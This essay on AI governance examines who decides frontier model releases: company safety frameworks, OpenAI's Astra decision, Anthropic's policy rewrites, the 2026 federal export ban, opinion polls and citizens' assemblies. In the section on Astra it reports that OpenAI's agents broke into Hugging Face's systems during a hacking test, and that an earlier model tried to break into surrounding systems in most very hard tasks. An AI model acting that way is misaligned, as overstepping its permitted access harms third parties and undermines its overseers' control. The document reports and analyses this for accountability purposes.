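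At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company staff reviews test results and recommends a decision. The chief executive, or someone they pick, appoints the group's members for one-year terms, makes the final decision and can act without the group. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI's framework doesn't name the members. The board can reverse a decision, and OpenAI (2025) said its board's safety committee has the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved.

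Google requires "the appropriate governance function" to accept the remaining risk before it releases a model that has reached one of its thresholds. It doesn't say who performs this function, and the governance section of its safety framework is one paragraph long. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judged the latest version an improvement overall, because Google now tracks some risks earlier and asks for stronger security. But someone who thought Google had released a dangerous model would not know whose decision to question. Childs made the same complaint about the long ballot, which hid responsibility among dozens of obscure officials.

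| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the final decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate | An unnamed "governance function" |
| Role of the board | Is told of decisions, and must approve some | Can reverse a decision | Not specified |
| Can change the thresholds | The board, after consulting the trust | Chief executive or a delegate, on the advisory group's advice | Google, with review by unnamed corporate bodies |
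| What outsiders learn | Risk reports with some redactions, and sometimes an outside review | Test results and reasons for major releases, with some redactions | Reports on individual models; governments may learn more about serious risks |

Anthropic goes furthest in letting outsiders check its reasoning. It shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, protects staff who report violations, and discloses each redaction in the public version. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for an outside review. A review is required only if a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and omits so much that readers couldn't judge its conclusions. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. They can publish their criticisms but can't stop a release.

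### OpenAI's first model at the Critical level

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, the higher of the company's two thresholds. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements.

OpenAI was already being more careful because its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an earlier hacking test. It had stopped some training for two weeks afterwards, and it restarted one large training run only on 28 August. In *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI released Astra two days later, along with its *Safety overview*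 (2026).

The threshold led OpenAI to delay parts of the work, strengthen its safeguards and warn the public about a dangerous capability before launch. In tests where people tried to trick the models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the previous model. In another test, the previous model tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time when it faced a very hard task, while Astra never did.

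OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests, judged the results and sold the product. In the first test, Astra failed to refuse about one request in twelve, and OpenAI relied on other safeguards to catch them. OpenAI alone decided that the remaining risk to the public was acceptably low.

Outsiders also can't easily tell whether OpenAI kept its own rule. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified good enough safeguards. OpenAI continued some work on Astra under stricter controls. That would be consistent with the framework if the controls were good enough, but OpenAI itself judged whether they were.

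At about the same time, OpenAI dissolved the team that monitored catastrophic risks and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news coverage from mid-August. This shows that a company can reorganise its own overseers in the middle of a major safety decision, but not that the change made the Astra decision worse.

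### How Anthropic changed its main commitment

In 2024, Anthropic's policy still committed it to not training or deploying a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. By early 2026, the company was finding its thresholds harder to apply. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) reported that its latest model had not crossed the threshold for AI research, but that ruling that out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

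Anthropic now separates what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if other companies don't. It commits to delaying highly capable models if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if every competitor at that level has strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. It may also pause in other circumstances but doesn't have to.

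Anthropic's reason is that if careful companies pause while others go ahead, the least careful will set the pace. Whether this is right depends on how competitors react. Suppose a careless company would create a 5% risk of catastrophe if it were alone at the frontier. A careful company that stayed in the race might add 1 percentage point of risk but develop safety methods that cut its competitor's risk to 3%, for a total of about 4%, so continuing would be safer than pausing. But if the competition made the careless company hurry and its risk rose to 6%, the total would be about 7%, and pausing would be safer.

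Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the first. It also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". The board and the trust must approve any decision based largely on this kind of comparison, which partly addresses the conflict of interest. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI governance research institute, describes another benefit of the new risk reports, which let Anthropic warn that the industry's overall risk is unacceptably high even if the company decides to proceed. Such a warning could help voters and legislators, but it would also mean that a company had knowingly exposed people, without asking them, to a risk it considered unacceptable.

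Anthropic revised the AI research threshold again in July. Under the new wording, AI tools that only kept AI progress at its usual speed would not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been half as fast without them. Anthropic publicly explained that the threshold was meant to detect dramatic, self-reinforcing acceleration and had proved difficult to define. This reason is sensible, but the change also made the threshold harder to cross at a time when the company's models were getting closer to it.

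In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the February rewrite of the company's policy. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors did not adopt similar ones. He acknowledged that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself. The blogger TheZvi concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that "the central principle is trust" because the company can change the terms at any time.

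Karnofsky is right, but his point supports the critics' conclusion. A commitment that the company can revise whenever it becomes burdensome gives the public little protection beyond the company's good intentions. The nuclear regulators published a draft and asked for comments before revising their safety goals. Anthropic only has to publish a new policy by the day it takes effect, so outsiders can see exactly what has changed but have no formal chance to object beforehand.

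### From the Seoul promises to California's law

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies jointly promised governments for the first time that they would publish safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risk, and that they would not develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve developers with published frameworks, so the summit probably helped spread the practice.

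The governments at Seoul had no way to enforce the promises. Google, for example, had agreed to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations and to be open about its risk assessments. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document where developers normally give this information. Google replied that the model had gone through testing before release. Google published a card later that month, after press criticism, and faced no penalty.

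California made some of these promises compulsory. Its Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's elected attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

The law lets companies set their own thresholds. OpenAI (2026) announced in May how it would comply and set out the details in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. This is a wider scope than that of the company's Preparedness Framework, which covers disasters with thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But OpenAI still defines which levels of capability count as dangerous and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Its legal department oversees changes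 to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and the company publishes its reasons for any important change within 30 days.

This makes a developer accountable for keeping its commitments, but not for how much risk it accepts. A city manager who could write the council's instructions would be accountable in much the same way. The attorney general could punish a developer for ignoring its threshold, but would have a much weaker case against one that had raised the threshold a month earlier and explained why.

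Elected officials also gained some influence over OpenAI when it changed its corporate structure, because it needed the consent of the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who are both elected. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), they obtained 20 concessions. The most important was that directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding on safety and security. This gives the two attorneys general a reason to ask questions about a release. But a director can sincerely believe that releasing a model serves the mission, and it would be hard to prove that money influenced the decision.

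### Federal decisions in 2026

The first major restriction of 2026 was still a company's decision. In April, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations so they could use the model's hacking ability to find and fix flaws in their own software. From June, the federal government played a much larger part in such decisions.

| Decision | Who decided | Power used | Public reason | Appeal |
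|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit Claude Mythos Preview, April | Anthropic | Control of its own product | The model's hacking ability | None for organisations left out |
| Create a voluntary testing framework, 2 June | President Trump | Executive order | Security without heavy regulation | Companies can decline to take part |
| Require a licence to give foreigners access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick | Export control law | National security, without details | Negotiation, or a lawsuit on narrow grounds |
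| Limit GPT-5.6 at first | OpenAI, at the government's request | None, because it was a request | The law requires none for a request | No order to challenge |
| Keep the testing framework unpublished, as of November | The administration | Control of its own documents | None in the framework's published record | Requests for the documents, or pressure from Congress |

The June order came out of a long argument inside the White House. An earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, but the administration scrapped it in May, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. In the final order, the administration asks companies to submit models voluntarily up to 30 days before release and disclaims any licensing requirement. In the order's text, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump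 credits American success in AI partly to a refusal to stifle it with "overly burdensome regulation".

Ten days later, the government in effect banned two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes a 24-hour scramble that began when security researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards. Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary about it. On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the company now needed a licence to give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to the models.

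The order applied to foreigners "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic cut off all its customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised other developers to consider whether they needed ways to check their users' nationality.

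The Commerce Department did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg obtained it. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. As Rasser notes, the public also didn't learn whether anyone independent had checked Amazon's findings. This matters because Amazon is both a major investor in Anthropic and a developer of competing models. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, after a dispute over how the military could use its models, and some observers suspected retaliation. Rasser's argument doesn't depend on that suspicion, because even if the security concern was justified, the government had no established procedure for testing it or choosing a milder remedy.

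The legal basis was also doubtful. Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, but it is unclear whether a foreigner who uses a model on an American server has received an export, since the software never leaves the country. An Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order went beyond any power Congress had granted. The act exempts decisions under it from the usual court review of whether an agency acted reasonably, so a challenger has to show that the department broke the Constitution or had no power to act.

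A week later, Lutnick withdrew the restrictions, lifting the ban that the lawsuit challenged. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes his second letter, which said a licence was "no longer required". Anthropic restored access on 1 July. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that the company had added safeguards, while Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* said it was unclear what had persuaded officials. Both may be right, but the public could not tell whether Anthropic had fixed a serious flaw or the government had overreacted to a minor one.

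The government then relied more on requests. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to. A company may find such a request hard to refuse if the same government can take its models off the market with a letter. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. In October, the administration had still not published the testing framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. In early November, the news site The Information reported that officials were refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore could not tell what the government did with its early access to a model, or whether it could have stopped a release such as Astra's.

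### Whether either side was accountable

Company executives are accountable to their boards, which can dismiss them but can find that power difficult to use. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had voted to remove him were leaving the board. A city council can usually dismiss its manager without risking the loss of the city's whole workforce.

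Even a strong board would not give the public control, because the public doesn't choose its members. Anthropic's trustees are more independent of shareholders than ordinary directors, but they choose their own successors. Most people affected by a release have no vote in any of these companies. They can stop buying the product, but that doesn't stop someone else from using it to attack a hospital's computers.

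The federal government has a better claim to a public mandate, though an indirect one. Lutnick is unelected and serves a president who can dismiss him at any time, much like a department head under a strong mayor. Voters chose the president on many issues at once, and his order of 2 June had just promised to avoid burdensome regulation, so it is hard to say whether they had endorsed that order or the ban of 12 June.

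Voters also can't punish Trump at the next presidential election, because he can't run again. In Maskin and Tirole's model, an official in a final term does what they prefer. Congress could still change the law, and its members can ask questions. Representative Sam Liccardo's office published a letter to the Commerce Department about the controls, dated 18 June. But a single member can't force the department to answer.

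Companies therefore published more of their reasoning than the government did, but gave the public almost no power over the result. The government had legal power and some democratic authority, but it didn't explain its most drastic decision well enough for voters to judge it. Neither was fully accountable to the public. The government's failure was easier to correct, because officials could have published their reasons without changing who held power.

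### The case for speed and secrecy

Companies can defend some of what they did. They know their models best and can respond to new evidence within days, as OpenAI did in August. In 2024, Anthropic stopped committing to particular tests in advance because its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them all. Companies also redact some findings because a detailed account of how a model could help make a weapon would be dangerous.

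The government's argument is stronger in an emergency. If a way around a model's safeguards is spreading, waiting for a public hearing could let criminals use it for weeks, and publishing the method would also help them. Anthropic accepted the principle that government should be able to block unsafe releases. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), it asked for a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts".

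The need to act quickly is a good reason to explain a decision later, but not to leave it unexplained. Under the model city charter, a council can suspend its manager at once but must give its reasons and allow fifteen days for a reply. The ban on Anthropic's models lasted more than fifteen days. The need for secrecy could justify withholding the method Amazon found, but it doesn't explain why the department could not say how serious a flaw has to be to justify a ban, who had checked the evidence, or what had changed by 30 June.

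The secrecy argument is also weak for much of what companies publish late. OpenAI announced on 1 September that it would share further details of Astra's safety tests at launch, and it launched the model two days later. If those details were safe to publish on release day, they would have been safe to publish a few weeks earlier, when outside specialists could still have challenged them. Waiting for their comments would have cost OpenAI sales and kept a useful tool from people who defend computer systems. Those are real drawbacks, but OpenAI alone decided that they mattered more than an outside check.

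## What the public wants, in opinion polls and citizens' panels

The companies and officials who decided on AI releases in 2026 did not have to ask the public how much risk it would accept. Pollsters asked thousands of Americans related questions that year, and a few organisers brought residents together to discuss AI at length. The polls are strong evidence that most people want AI companies to be more careful, but much weaker evidence about who they want to decide.

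### Support for safety standards

Quinnipiac University polled 1,202 American adults from 24 to 27 September 2026 and found that 86% supported requiring AI companies "to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows down AI development", while 9% opposed it (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Because the question mentioned slower development, the result is better evidence of support for such standards than general agreement that safety is good would be. Gallup had also found in 2025 that Americans preferred to keep rules on AI safety and security even if development slowed.

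Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports similar results from a poll of 1,690 adults. Of these, 89% wanted independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% wanted the federal government to have the authority to block risky ones. Verasight published the figures on 13 July, two weeks after the Commerce Department lifted its ban on two Anthropic models, so some respondents may have had that ban in mind.

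Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction. Austin doesn't give the wording, sample or dates. The second figure combines two policies that people may support for different reasons. In Quinnipiac's poll, 72% would oppose a new data centre in their own community, and Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) links that opposition to rising electricity prices. Some people could therefore support the pause because they worry about their electricity bills, without having considered AI risks such as biological weapons.

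The wording of a question can greatly change a poll's result. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from the same year.

| Poll | Sample | Subject of the question | Too fast, or slow down or stop | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Whether "the use of artificial intelligence" is moving too quickly | 59% | 64% | 54% |
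| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What companies should do about "the speed of A.I. research and development" | 55% | 68% | 41% |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | What companies should do "until their safety can be evaluated" | 77% | Not published | Not published |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Whether AI technology in the U.S. is "developing too fast" | 64% | 76% | 54% |
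| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Whether AI "is advancing too quickly or too slowly" | 71% | 82% | 59% |

About a week apart, CBS and Quinnipiac asked what AI companies should do, and their results differ by 22 points. Sampling error would rarely produce a gap of more than about 4 points. Part of the difference may come from how the pollsters found their respondents, but the wording is a more likely cause. Quinnipiac asked about "powerful AI systems" and offered the option of slowing down until someone had evaluated their safety. CBS gave no reason for slowing down and no end point. In the CBS poll, 12% chose to stop development, compared with 30% in Quinnipiac's.

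Support for caution also depends on what people think they would lose. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a December 2025 Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind. The Fox question let people choose caution without acknowledging that they might fall behind. In Quinnipiac's poll, 81% put safety before innovation and 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China, but Claims Journal notes that it is unclear how respondents would rank the two priorities.

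People may also have different technologies in mind when they answer. Suppose an AI company's staff and the public agree on what AI can already do, but most of the staff expect it to make Nobel-level discoveries within a few years and most of the public doesn't. If the staff are right, much of the public is judging a far weaker technology than the one it will get. Better forecasts wouldn't necessarily make people more cautious, since AI that capable would bring more cures as well as more danger. Being right about this also wouldn't make the staff better judges of acceptable risk, especially as their pay depends on the company's success.

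### Who people want to decide

Poll results on who should lead AI regulation are less consistent. Of the 1,330 adults surveyed for the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* in February and March 2026, about 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states, and a third were not sure. By October, 74% of voters in a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026).

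*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports another poll, of 1,502 registered voters, in which voters in both parties wanted the American public to decide the future of AI instead of Silicon Valley billionaires. A new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a politician the AI industry had campaigned against, commissioned the poll. The result doesn't tell us much, because few people would tell a pollster that they wanted billionaires to decide. "The public" could also decide through Congress, a referendum or a citizens' panel, and these could reach different decisions.

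All of these findings are compatible with Quinnipiac's 86%. Suppose 86 people in 100 support independent standards, of whom 30 want a federal agency to set them, 25 want a board of scientists, 20 want Congress and 11 want an industry-funded body. Supporters of each option could cite the 86% figure, although no option is the first choice of more than 30 people. Many people might accept any of the four, but a question about standards can't show that. Nor can it show how strict people want the standards to be. A regulator that allowed a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe per release and one that allowed 1 in a million would both be enforcing an independent standard.

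Some people may take "independent" to mean independent of AI companies, whose leaders 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents trusted little or not at all. Others may take it to mean independent of politicians. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 39% said that neither party could be trusted to handle AI well, while 23% trusted the Democrats and 21% trusted the Republicans. A bipartisan agency might satisfy some of these people, but bipartisan membership did not stop the president from dismissing a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission without giving a cause.

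Voters also have little chance to express these views in an election. In the poll for Bores's organisation, AI came last of 13 issues voters said they cared about. A voter who wants a safer approach to AI but cares more about prices or health care will usually vote on those issues, just as a resident with one vote for the city council may put up with bad sewers because another issue matters more.

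### Do people want to leave decisions to experts?

In *Stealth Democracy* (2002), the political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse argued that many Americans don't want a bigger part in government. From a 1998 national survey and a series of focus groups, they concluded that most people dislike political argument, get involved mainly to stop politicians from serving themselves, and would gladly leave decisions to someone competent who had nothing to gain from them. The book calls this form of government "stealth" democracy because such people want democratic controls to exist but would rather not use or even see them. In the survey, about 31% agreed that government would run better if independent, unelected experts made the decisions, and 32% said the same of successful business people.

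This is close to what reformers promised voters in a city manager, and some of the polls on AI seem to support it. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or industry to deal with AI safeguards. In July 2026, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline* (2026), Americans thought, on average, that 57% of the focus in policy debates should be on science and 42% on the public's values. This doesn't mean that 57% of people would leave the matter to scientists, since respondents were dividing up the focus of the debate and on average gave nearly half of it to values.

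Other researchers doubt that people really prefer stealth democracy. Michael Neblo and colleagues (2010) pointed out that the original survey offered only statements that favoured it. They wrote opposite versions, including one that said the people and their representatives should have the final say instead of unelected experts. Large majorities agreed with these too, including many people who had agreed with the originals. Neblo and colleagues then offered people a chance to discuss policy with their member of Congress. Younger and poorer people, who tend to stay out of ordinary politics, were especially willing. In Britain, Paul Webb (2013) found that some discontented citizens wanted to take part more, while others wanted to be left alone.

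Neblo's evidence is more convincing for AI because it includes what people did when offered a real chance to take part. It suggests that many people choose experts over politicians because they distrust the politicians, and would want a say if they thought it would count. Even on Hibbing and Theiss-Morse's account, people would accept only experts who have nothing to gain from the decisions. That would rule out the company staff who made most of the release decisions in 2026, however much they know.

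### How a citizens' panel works

A poll records what people think before they have had much reason to study a question. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, says polling provides "only broad indicators" of how the public may judge different proposals. Citizens' panels are meant to show what people would think with time and information.

Organisers usually begin by writing to thousands of randomly chosen households. They draw lots among the volunteers to select a panel that matches the population by age, sex, education and region. Specialists and campaigners with different views brief the members and answer their questions. The members talk in small groups, with a moderator to stop anyone from dominating, and then vote on recommendations. A large panel is often called a citizens' assembly.

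Selection by lot would have helped Dayton's Socialists, who won no seats with 44% of the vote. If the city had drawn five commissioners at random from its voters, the chance of getting no Socialist would have been 0.56⁵, or about 6%. On a panel of 40 drawn the same way, a group that makes up 10% of the population would have no members only 1.5% of the time.

The lottery is fair only among people who agree to take part. Suppose half the public wants a pause in AI development. Organisers send 10,000 letters, and 6% of those who want a pause volunteer, compared with 3% of everyone else. Of the 450 volunteers, 300 want a pause, or two-thirds of the pool. Matching the panel to the public by age and education won't correct this unless those traits predict people's views. Organisers can balance the panel by opinion too, as Britain's climate assembly did in 2020 when it chose members partly by how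 worried they were about climate change.

Opinions can change during a panel for reasons other than the discussion. For example, support for a safety limit might rise from 50% to 62% among panel members, while news of an AI accident raises it from 50% to 57% among similar people who didn't take part. The panel would then account for 5 of the 12 points. Without a comparison group, organisers would probably credit the panel with all 12.

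### Panels on AI so far

AI companies have run several of the largest exercises. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* describes an online forum that Meta ran with Stanford University in 2022, in which nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries discussed harassment in virtual reality. Meta held two more in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 1,000 people, on questions such as how open AI chatbots should be with their users and how long companies should keep data. On the whole, participants in the 2023 forum became more positive about AI's effects.

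None of these questions was about whether to release a model or how much danger to accept. The forums didn't change who makes the rules either. Alice Siu, who helps run the Stanford laboratory that worked on the forums, still complained in *Let the Public Govern AI* (2025) that a small group of people often decides behind closed doors how AI should behave.

Anthropic can choose whether to use public input when it decides on principles for its models. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit group, to collect principles from about 1,000 Americans, and trained a test model on them. In some areas this model was less biased than the one Anthropic had trained on its own principles. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which a small internal team had written without the public's suggestions but with help from a few outside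 experts and from Claude.

Governments can also consult the public too late. In early 2024, Belgium brought together 60 residents chosen by lot to discuss AI in the European Union over three weekends. EU negotiators had agreed on the main terms of the AI Act the previous December, so the panel could comment on Europe's most important AI law but not shape it.

More local panels have followed in the United States. Rose names the Snohomish Civic Assembly on AI, the Utah Common Ground Panels on AI and Engaged California, the state's online deliberation programme. Although Rose worked on Meta's forums and strongly favours such exercises, he or she doesn't mention any law, safety threshold or release decision that one of these panels changed. Rose's main evidence that public input restores trust comes from Taiwan, where trust rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020 while Audrey Tang introduced new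 ways to consult the public online. Taiwan also changed its governing party in 2016 and handled the first year of COVID-19 unusually well, so the consultations may account for only a small part of the rise.

### The proposal for a global assembly

In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023), Landemore, Sorota and Tang called for panels chosen by lot to help govern AI. Hélène Landemore is a political theorist at Yale, and Tang was Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (September 2026), Landemore and Tang proposed a global citizens' assembly on how fast companies should develop frontier models. Its members would reflect the diversity of humanity, and it would be independent of AI companies and national governments.

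Landemore and Tang start from a problem that AI companies themselves had just described. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours. But each company fears that its competitors will not slow down, and the American and Chinese governments have the same fear about each other. Landemore and Tang compare this to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare.

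Suppose that a slowdown by all five leading companies would be worth 10 to each of them, and racing ahead would be worth 6. A company that slowed down while another raced would get nothing. If a company thinks each of its four rivals is 85% likely to hold back, the chance that all four will is 0.85⁴, or 52%. Slowing down is then worth only 5.2, so the company races. If it thinks each rival is 90% likely to hold back, the chance that all four will is 66%, and slowing down is worth 6.6. A small gain in trust would therefore change the company's decision without anyone forcing it.

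The result is different if one company could gain much more by racing while the others held back. Suppose racing alone would be worth 15 without a catastrophe and 0 with one. If the chance of catastrophe is r, racing is worth 15(1 − r), which is more than 10 whenever r is below a third. A company that put the risk at 10% would expect 13.5 from racing, and would race even if it completely trusted its rivals to hold back. Landemore and Tang argue that a temporary lead isn't worth the risk of ruining everyone, including the leader. That will persuade only those who already think the risk is high. Hendrix quotes President Trump telling reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins", which suggests that he sees a prize worth racing for.

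The proposal calls for verification, and for a witness that every side finds credible, when companies and governments do want to slow down together. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Landemore and Tang object that these evaluators can't reassure a rival if the companies engage them and set the thresholds they apply. Their objection is a good reason to want an independent body, but a weaker reason to choose its members by lot. Ordinary people can't tell whether a company has slowed its training, so the assembly would depend on evaluators too. But it could say with more authority than the evaluators how much risk people around the world will accept.

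American politicians may still refuse to listen to a global assembly. If its 1,000 members mirrored the world's population, about 40 would be American and 170 Chinese. That is fair to the billions of people who would share the risk and have no vote in American elections. But US officials would doubt, probably rightly, that the Chinese members could speak freely.

### Speed and secret evidence

France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, one of the best-known assemblies, took nine months. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after it announced that the model might have reached the company's Critical level for hacking. No assembly could have met, learned the subject and reached a decision in that time.

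Landemore's answer, in an earlier plan from August 2026, is a faster first step in which AI systems such as ChatGPT would ask hundreds of millions of users what they want from AI and what it should never do, then produce a draft statement within months. People would then correct the draft in online discussions, and national assemblies would follow, then a global one. This could work for general principles. But Anthropic revised its safety policy twice in the first seven months of 2026, so by the time a consultation finished, the thresholds it covered might no longer exist.

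A better answer is to keep panels out of urgent decisions. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a forum post from August 2026, argues that assemblies are well suited to deciding how much risk to accept in pursuit of which values, but not to diagnosing a technical failure. Assemblies could also set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and judge afterwards whether officials kept to them.

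The same division helps with secrecy. To decide whether a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe is too high, members need to know how reliable the tests are and how widely the experts' estimates vary, but not how a model could help someone make a weapon. Specialists can explain most of what members need to know without revealing anything dangerous. Reviewing a past decision is harder, because the secret evidence may be the main reason for it. A panel asked to judge the June ban on Anthropic's models, for example, would have needed someone it trusted to check Amazon's findings on its behalf.

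### Who writes the question

A panel's organisers choose its question, experts and reading material. The question alone can change the result considerably. In the polls, support for slowing or stopping AI ranged from 55% to 77% depending on what was asked. Panel members have time to challenge the wording, but they can't easily notice an option or an expert that the organisers left out.

The weakest part of Landemore's August plan is that AI companies would run the first stage. Landemore acknowledges that AI models are not neutral, and cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 of them with survey respondents in 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's. Landemore suggests reporting results separately by region, having several models debate one another, and letting people correct the draft later. These are useful checks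 on how the companies summarise the answers, but they wouldn't stop a company from asking what people want AI to do for them instead of whether it should release its next model.

The users of a few AI products also don't represent humanity. Landemore replies that early democratic constitutions left out women, and that later generations corrected them. That is true, but the people left out had to live under the rules in the meantime. The September proposal is better on this point because the assembly would be independent of the companies. Someone would still have to pay for it and choose its experts. Landemore's August essay suggests that the United Nations convene the final assembly. The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to make public deliberation part of international talks on AI.

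### What happens to the recommendations

A company or government can ignore a panel. In the August essay, Landemore compares a global AI constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners still cite. Those who refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research, or to favourable deals on chips and computing power. Such penalties might work against a small country but would hardly threaten the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. A declaration that gains force over decades would also come too late to affect the next few generations of models.

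Experience with national assemblies suggests that their effect depends heavily on what politicians commit to beforehand. France's convention had 150 members and made 149 proposals. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but he rejected three straight away, and the government and parliament weakened many of the others. At their last meeting, the members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their work. In Ireland, 64% of an assembly of 99 citizens recommended allowing abortion without restriction as to reason. The government put the constitutional ban to a referendum in 2018, and 66% of voters chose to remove it. The Irish assembly had no more legal power than the French convention, but the referendum result was binding.

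*Democratic AI is Possible*, a 2024 paper, proposes "Democracy Levels" for evaluating how democratic decisions about AI are. The levels are useful here because a citizens' panel can have more or less influence without having the final say. For example, a legislature could promise to vote on a panel's proposed risk limit by a fixed date, or require a technical body to publish its reasons if it departs from that limit.

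There is a good case against making the panel's decision final, because its members go home afterwards and nobody can dismiss them if they chose badly. Paris has a permanent assembly of 100 residents chosen by lot, and an essay in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* examines how its members draft proposals together with others. In 2024 the elected city council adopted the assembly's first bill, on homelessness. Parisians who dislike the result can still vote out the council members who passed it.

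## How existing and proposed AI safety bodies answer to the public

A citizens' panel can recommend a limit on risk, but someone still has to test AI models against it and act when one fails. Several technical bodies already do parts of this work, and American politicians and companies proposed more during 2026. Six questions help compare these bodies: who appoints the people in charge, who can dismiss them, who sets the acceptable level of risk, who pays, what the body publishes, and who can overrule it or hear an appeal.

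### Bodies that already exist

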